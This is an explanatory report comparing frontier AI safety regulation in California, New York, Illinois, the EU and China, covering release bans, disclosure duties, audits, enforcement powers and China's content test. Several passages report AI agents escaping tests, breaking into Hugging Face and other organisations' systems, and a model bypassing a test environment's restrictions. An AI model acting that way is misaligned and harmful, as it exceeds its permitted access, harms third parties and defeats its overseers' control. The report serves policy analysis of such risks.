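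Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November Bonta announced a lawsuit that also accused the company of stonewalling the investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

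The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The older laws let the state ask a court to order changes at the company, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

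As of 5 December 2026, Bonta had not announced any penalty under SB 53.

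## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten from a release ban into a disclosure law

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of dangerous frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after its sponsors agreed to replace it. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is still called the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it contains no release ban and takes most of its wording from SB 53.

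### The two versions side by side

The legislature's version is the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), and its replacement is Senate Bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | June 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developer must have appropriate safeguards in place before deployment | Developer must describe its safeguards and follow its own framework |
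| Safety document | Safety and security protocol, with a detailed testing procedure | Safety framework on the same ten subjects as California's |
| Test results | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Public summaries with each new model |
| Internal use | Counts as deployment, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Does not count as deployment, but the state receives regular risk summaries |
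| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Supervising body | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
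| Court orders | Attorney General can seek an injunction | Civil penalties only |
| Effective date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The rewrite made some parts of the bill stricter. It added the public report on each new model and lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic. It also gave smaller frontier developers some basic publishing and reporting duties, where the June version had given them none.

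Some accounts overstate what the June version contained. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists an annual outside audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed. Both were in the New York State Senate's first draft of March 2025, but legislators took them out before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said New York labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have done.

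### The words that disappeared

The release ban was a single sentence in section 1421(2). It prohibited large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The safeguards clause just before it dealt with the same risk. The amendment's second section repeals the whole article, rather than editing these clauses, and adds a new article with no equivalent of either. The closest remaining language is in the opening findings, which express the legislature's expectation that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" but create no duty.

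No official would have reviewed a model before release under the June version. The ban did not depend on the developer's opinion, although MultiState described it as applying to models that the developer determines to be too dangerous. The developer would have decided first whether a model could be released, and a court could have disagreed later. That puts the June version at the third point on the scale of duties, alongside SB 1047. It was somewhat more lenient than SB 1047 on misuse by other people. Such harm counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

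Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and that its filters often fail to block the request. Under the June version, the company would have broken the law by releasing the model if a court agreed that the risk was unreasonable, even if the company's own protocol permitted the release. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt. The company also could not have used the model internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

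Under the March version, the company may release the same model as long as it publishes a summary of the alarming results by the day of release and does not break any promise in its own framework. When Hochul first proposed the change, Lapowsky noted in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into…* that a developer would have to publish its test results but could release a model that had failed.

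One condition on release remains. Before a large developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

### Incidents and scope

The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but not their original definition of a reportable incident. The June version required developers to report stolen model weights, a serious failure of controls or a model acting autonomously, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The March version uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights, for example, now counts only if it results in death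 or injury.

San Francisco Public Press (2026) described this as a change from early warning to documenting disasters afterwards. That is nearly right, but a company must still report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Under a definition that New York has now copied, California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The case for requiring a report would have been strong under the June version, because agents escaped a test and broke into another company, though the exception for evaluation might have kept the test itself outside the deployment ban.

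The change from computing costs to revenue also excludes some companies from the heavier duties. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it has much revenue. The June version would have covered such a company once it had spent $100 million on training.

The earlier version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if they cost more than $5 million to train. Even then, the duties applied only to a developer that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that removing the distillation clause "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique. That goes too far, because the clause would have put duties on DeepSeek only if it had also passed the $100 million threshold.

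### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

New York's governor can sign a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass specified changes later, called chapter amendments. MultiState reported that Hochul had demanded them for about one in seven bills. The governor can also wait until the end of the year to decide. The delay mattered for the RAISE Act because California enacted SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a finished text that the same companies would have to obey in California from January 2026.

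On 9 December, Hochul sent the legislature a version that replaced the whole bill with California's wording almost verbatim, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. This was a fair criticism of the release ban. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and unlike SB 1047 it gave courts no list of factors to consider when judging a developer's care. But Hochul could have asked for a definition. In the memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, she called the agreed changes "certain clarifications", which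 understates them, since they repealed the central prohibition.

Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill since the summer. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought some of its definitions were too broad or unclear and saw a risk to smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, Lapowsky reported. In the week that Hochul sent back her rewrite, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements attacking Bores, who was a candidate for Congress.

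Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. It is less clear whether the pressure influenced Hochul. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed, as a "gut reaction", that the committee had scared her. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions, and Bores had also helped raise about $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources also said that her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked. Lobbying probably made a weaker bill more attractive to her, but it doesn't fully explain why she copied California's so closely.

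On 11 December, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". He had announced the order before Hochul's proposal became public. Matching California let her answer the complaint that every state was writing different rules. It did less to protect the act in court, because Davis Wright Tremaine expected federal lawyers to argue, among other things, that disclosure duties violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. That argument applies at least as well to the rewritten act as to a release ban.

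Legislators finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. But the law firm Alston & Bird told its clients that the June version would take effect on 19 March. Based on these dates, New York appears to have had a release ban in force for eight days.

### What each side said of the result

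Bores presented the agreement as a victory. He said in City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) that the sponsors had moved the law beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was "merely a first step". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quoted his statement that they had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill.

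His claim is true of reporting and oversight. Besides the shorter deadline, the sponsors won a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The new office can also write regulations and consider further reporting duties, which California's emergency office cannot do. On release, though, the act goes no further than California's law, and it has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower section.

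Gounardes was less triumphant by January. He told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome, but that the governor's office would not accept his view on incident reporting and the sponsors might try to fix that later.

The industry's response suggests it got much of what it wanted. Leading the Future had called the legislature's bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" state regulation. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California and thanked Hochul. Newsom boasted in January that New York had "adopted our approach".

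### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois followed the same model but restored an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its House of Representatives unanimously passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026 (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law has not yet taken effect. Most of it applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

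From then on, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) rightly calls this a significant step beyond California and New York, since neither state requires an outside audit.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published framework. The auditor does not have to test what a model can do or judge whether its safeguards are good enough, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Some descriptions make the audit sound like a safety test. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to "independent inspections of AI systems".

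This still addresses a weakness of SB 53, since an auditor with access to the company's records could discover a skipped test that outsiders would miss. But if a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, neither an auditor nor the Attorney General has much to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre answered that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own promises does not require agreement on what makes a model safe. That answer is convincing when the promises are precise, but to check vague promises, auditors will need the standards that the trade groups said were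 missing.

### Three states, one approach

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

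Repeating California's duties in another state gives the public little new information, since people everywhere can already read a framework published on a company's website. Lapowsky thought the main effect of copying SB 53 would be to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. That could matter if California's attorney general does not punish them.

The release ban in the June version covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York, so a company would have had to comply or keep the model out of the state. MultiState expected this to make the bill a national standard in practice. By repealing the ban, New York removed a limit that could have affected releases across the country.

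## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act is stricter than the state laws of California, New York and Illinois in two ways. It requires developers to reduce the risks of their most capable models, as well as test for and describe those risks. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the market. But the Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

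### Which models the rules cover

The rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no numerical threshold like the American laws' 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so it covers more kinds of harm but is harder to apply.

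A model qualifies as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the same duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

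*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. The company does not have to wait for a set period or for a reply before releasing the model.

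### Four duties and no approval

The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
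- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties requires a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model. Article 55 also doesn't set a level of risk above which release is unlawful. A company that released a model with a known, unmitigated danger would probably breach the second duty, but the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

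The Act requires less public disclosure than SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Under *Article 53*, developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request, but they have to publish only a summary of the training data.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

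### The Code of Practice, from framework to release

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to show companies how to meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter covers the four duties in Article 55 and sets out the following steps for developers.

The company writes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible, and when during development it will run lighter tests. For example, it might test after a certain amount of training or before it gives more employees access to the model. It also sends the framework to the AI Office.

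Every signer must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks that its own model might create.

For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable **risk tiers**, based mainly on what the model can do, and states which safeguards each tier requires. It might put a model that explains textbook virology in a low tier and one that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen in a high tier. At least one tier must be above any the model has already reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous.

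The company must evaluate its model, and testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The company can skip this outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

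The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for flaws in the tests and later changes to the model. The law firm Kennedys stresses that the company must be able to show why each risk is acceptable, given the safeguards in place.

**Report to the AI Office.** Before release, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report covering the risks it found, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. The law firm BCLP summarises this as a duty to provide the report before release, which is a little too strict. The Code allows a company acting in good faith to delay the report by up to 15 business days if it provides a shorter interim report, so the AI Office may receive the full report three weeks after the public starts using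 the model.

After release, the company must monitor the model, update its report and notify the AI Office of serious incidents. According to BCLP, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike the theft of model weights under the American state laws.

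### A release condition that developers apply to themselves

The Code's most important commitment is that a signer will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signer must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, and then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

This puts the Code at the third point on the scale of duties, with SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill, but it gives the developer more control than those bills, which left the final decision to a court. Under the Code, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself.

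A developer could, for example, require filters that stop 99% of requests for help with a pathogen, then test a new model and find that the filters stop only 90%. It would have to delay the release, improve the filters or lower the requirement to 90%. It could lower the requirement without outside approval, but it would have to justify the change to the AI Office, which could conclude that the company was no longer mitigating the risk as Article 55 requires. SB 53 gives California no similar basis for rejecting a weak framework.

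The promise is stronger in one respect than SB 1047's ban, which exempted training and evaluation, because signers also promise to stop developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But the Code is not a law. A company that broke this promise would lose its simplest way of proving compliance, and the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to fine it.

### Signers and holdouts

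The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant developers have signed. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

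A company that refuses the Code must still comply with Article 55. If it neither follows the Code nor complies with an official European technical standard, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could try to do this without promising to hold back a dangerous model, but it would need to explain how else it keeps the risk down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signers to face less paperwork and legal uncertainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

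### What the Commission can do to a model

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explained. It has three main powers over a model:

- **Demand information.** Under *Article 91*, it can ask for a company's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
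- **Evaluate the model.** Under *Article 92*, it can test a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or to the source code.
- **Require changes or withdrawal.** Under *Article 93*, it can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

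If a company refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, which is a stop order, the fourth point on the scale.

The wording leaves the Commission a lot of discretion over withdrawal. The Commission can require a company to mitigate a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The withdrawal clause does not repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company that lost access to the European market on that basis would almost certainly challenge the decision in court.

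The Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. During a dialogue, a developer can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding instead of imposing its own measure.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

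OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into the systems of three organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) described a similar incident with a Gemini model, which Google reported in September. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

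*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

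In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, it had not announced a fine or the withdrawal of any model.

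Any investigation will have to address the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development".

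One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to a model's development only once the model is on sale. The Act would then cover any model already available in the EU, but not the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading would fit the purpose of Article 55 better, since a model can attack another company before its release, but it fits the definition less well.

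The Commission cannot settle the point alone. Its guidelines on these models are not binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Signers of the Code promised to manage risks during development, but the Commission can't use that voluntary promise to extend the law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, although some headlines described it as a delay to the whole law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards had made the high-risk rules more burdensome than expected.

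*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply. The Commission's edition of the Act, updated to 27 July, shows no amendments to the articles on classification, notification or the three powers over models. The threshold is still 10^25 operations.

The Omnibus also added Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office further powers to investigate and fine. These powers seem to matter more for supervising a chatbot than the model underneath it, because Article 75 deals with AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. The guide, however, describes them as powers over model developers.

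### Too strict, or too late

Meta justified its refusal by arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. CSET says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and considers this a strength. Exceeding industry practice does not necessarily mean exceeding the Act, since a company can follow normal practice and still fail to mitigate systemic risks as the law requires. Meta's argument is stronger for particular commitments, such as those on risk tiers and outside evaluators, which Article 55 never mentions. That is also why the Act lets companies prove compliance by means other than the Code.

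The experts who led the drafting wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and warned that the computing threshold might soon be a poor fit for that aim. As training becomes cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 operations without being near the frontier. These companies can ask the Commission for an exemption. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it had not done by the end of July 2026.

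Critics on the other side think the rules apply too late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had already applied for nearly a year, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents showed current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". Regnier, speaking for the Commission, answers that the Act is now "fully enforced", though the Commission has yet to complete a case.

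Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office can draw on outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

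The Act does not require approval before release, so having a small team at the AI Office does not delay releases. However, the public may be exposed to a model's risks while the team reviews it. If the AI Office takes two months to read a Model Report and find a serious flaw in it, people will already have been using the model during that time.

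## China's security assessment before public release

China, unlike the European Union, requires companies to go through the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public. A provider must assess its own service and then file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Providers had filed more than 1,200 services by the end of October 2026. The assessment mostly concerns the content a model produces, including its answers on political subjects. It hardly covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the risks that Western proposals aim to address.

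### Which services must file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They have no threshold for computing power or revenue, so they can apply to a small company's chatbot as well as to a frontier model.

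Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have to carry out the assessment and file. The Measures don't define that phrase, but the CAC seems to read it broadly, since its list includes assistants that run on phones.

Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt as long as they do not offer their AI to the mainland public. A developer can train a model, test it and let its own staff use it without filing anything. If OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened at a Chinese company, the rules would not have required a security assessment beforehand, because the agents were still in internal testing.

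The filing system works much like approval in practice, although the filing is not legally a licence. Article 17 requires a security assessment and the filing of algorithms, while a separate article covers services that need an "administrative permit". The Measures also give no grounds for refusing a filing. However, the CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and an app already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses. China therefore comes closest to the fifth point on the scale of duties, release only after approval, although the legal basis is weaker than for drug approval.

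### The test

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, sets out what a provider should test and what counts as a pass. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has the same pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it.

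Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
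| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums come to 1,130, so the provider can divide the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It should update the bank every month.

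The assessment starts with the training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

To test the model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does. The provider also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

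The questions that the model should answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model therefore can't pass by refusing every sensitive question, and other parts of the test check that its answers are acceptable.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. To pass, the chatbot must give at least 900 clean answers out of 1,000, refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of 300 ordinary questions. It gives 920 clean answers and refuses only 6 ordinary questions, but it fails because it refuses just 279 (93%) of the questions it should. The company retrains it to be more cautious. The chatbot now refuses 291 of those questions, but it also refuses 24 ordinary ones (8%) and fails again, so the company has to find a level of caution between the two.

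### How firm the pass marks are

A provider can run the whole assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work in-house, TC260's 2024 document requires the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment to sign the report. The company submits the signed report when it files.

That document also allows a report to conclude that the requirements are only "partially met". The company must then explain each gap and either show that another measure works as well or describe how it will meet the requirement later. The document doesn't specify whether a filing with such a report can succeed. The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 90% mark for clean answers, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix that is "for reference".

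Regulators can check more than the provider's report, because the Measures require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. But CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, found it unclear how far the stricter parts of the standard were enforceable, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the industry. After an important update to a model, the standard requires only that the company repeat the safety assessment in-house.

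### More than a thousand filings

Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, such as Shanghai's or Guangdong's. A service with a new model then completes its filing with the CAC at the national level. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs just a local registration, so the national regulator doesn't have to re-examine the same model for every product built on it.

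By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Shanghai's local list had reached 211 services by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

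Most of the recent growth has been in registration, the lighter, local procedure. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, up from 120 in May and June, according to *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. New registrations rose from 68 to 224 over the same period. Foreign companies also file. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

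The CAC's notice does not include application dates or the number of companies that gave up or had to reapply, so outsiders cannot calculate the average wait or the share of applicants that pass. The 133 filings completed in two months could each have taken three weeks or a year.

Any delay from the security assessment has not stopped Chinese companies from building large models quickly. Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told reporters in July that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open models with about a trillion parameters in the first half of the year. Worldwide downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

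This is good evidence that an approval requirement need not halt an industry, but weaker evidence that a government could review severe risks as quickly. Most of the 1,245 services cannot be frontier models, since few companies build those. The assessment also consists largely of test questions, and a company's own staff can mark the answers. Testing whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen takes specialists and much more time.

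### What a pass leaves open

The standard's list of 31 risks does not include a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, break into a network or escape human control. A company might include questions about bomb-making under "promotion of terrorism", but the standard does not require this.

Even if the test included questions about dangerous capabilities, a model could give dangerous answers and still pass. Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions ask for help with a pathogen, and the model gives full instructions every time. Its score falls by one percentage point. If 950 of its other answers are acceptable, it passes the content test comfortably. A 90% pass mark makes some sense for insults or factual errors, where each bad answer does limited harm, but not for a capability that could kill thousands of people the first time somebody uses it.

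In one sentence of its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing that sentence.

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The content test has no questions designed to detect that behaviour.

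Researchers disagree about whether to call the system safety regulation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's standards use the term "AI safety" for practices that fit the Communist Party's control of information. CSET took a more mixed view when it translated TC260's 2024 document. It noted that other countries also recognise risks such as biased algorithms, personal data leaks and copyright breaches, but that the guidance on politics and history reflects a tightly censored internet.

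China requires models to be politically compliant before release, but not to be safe from catastrophic misuse. "Core values" questions make up at least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank. If the sample reflects that share, a model that gets all of them wrong can score no more than 80%. The assessment is still more than a censorship test, because discrimination has the largest guaranteed share of the bank.

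### Frontier risks in Chinese guidance

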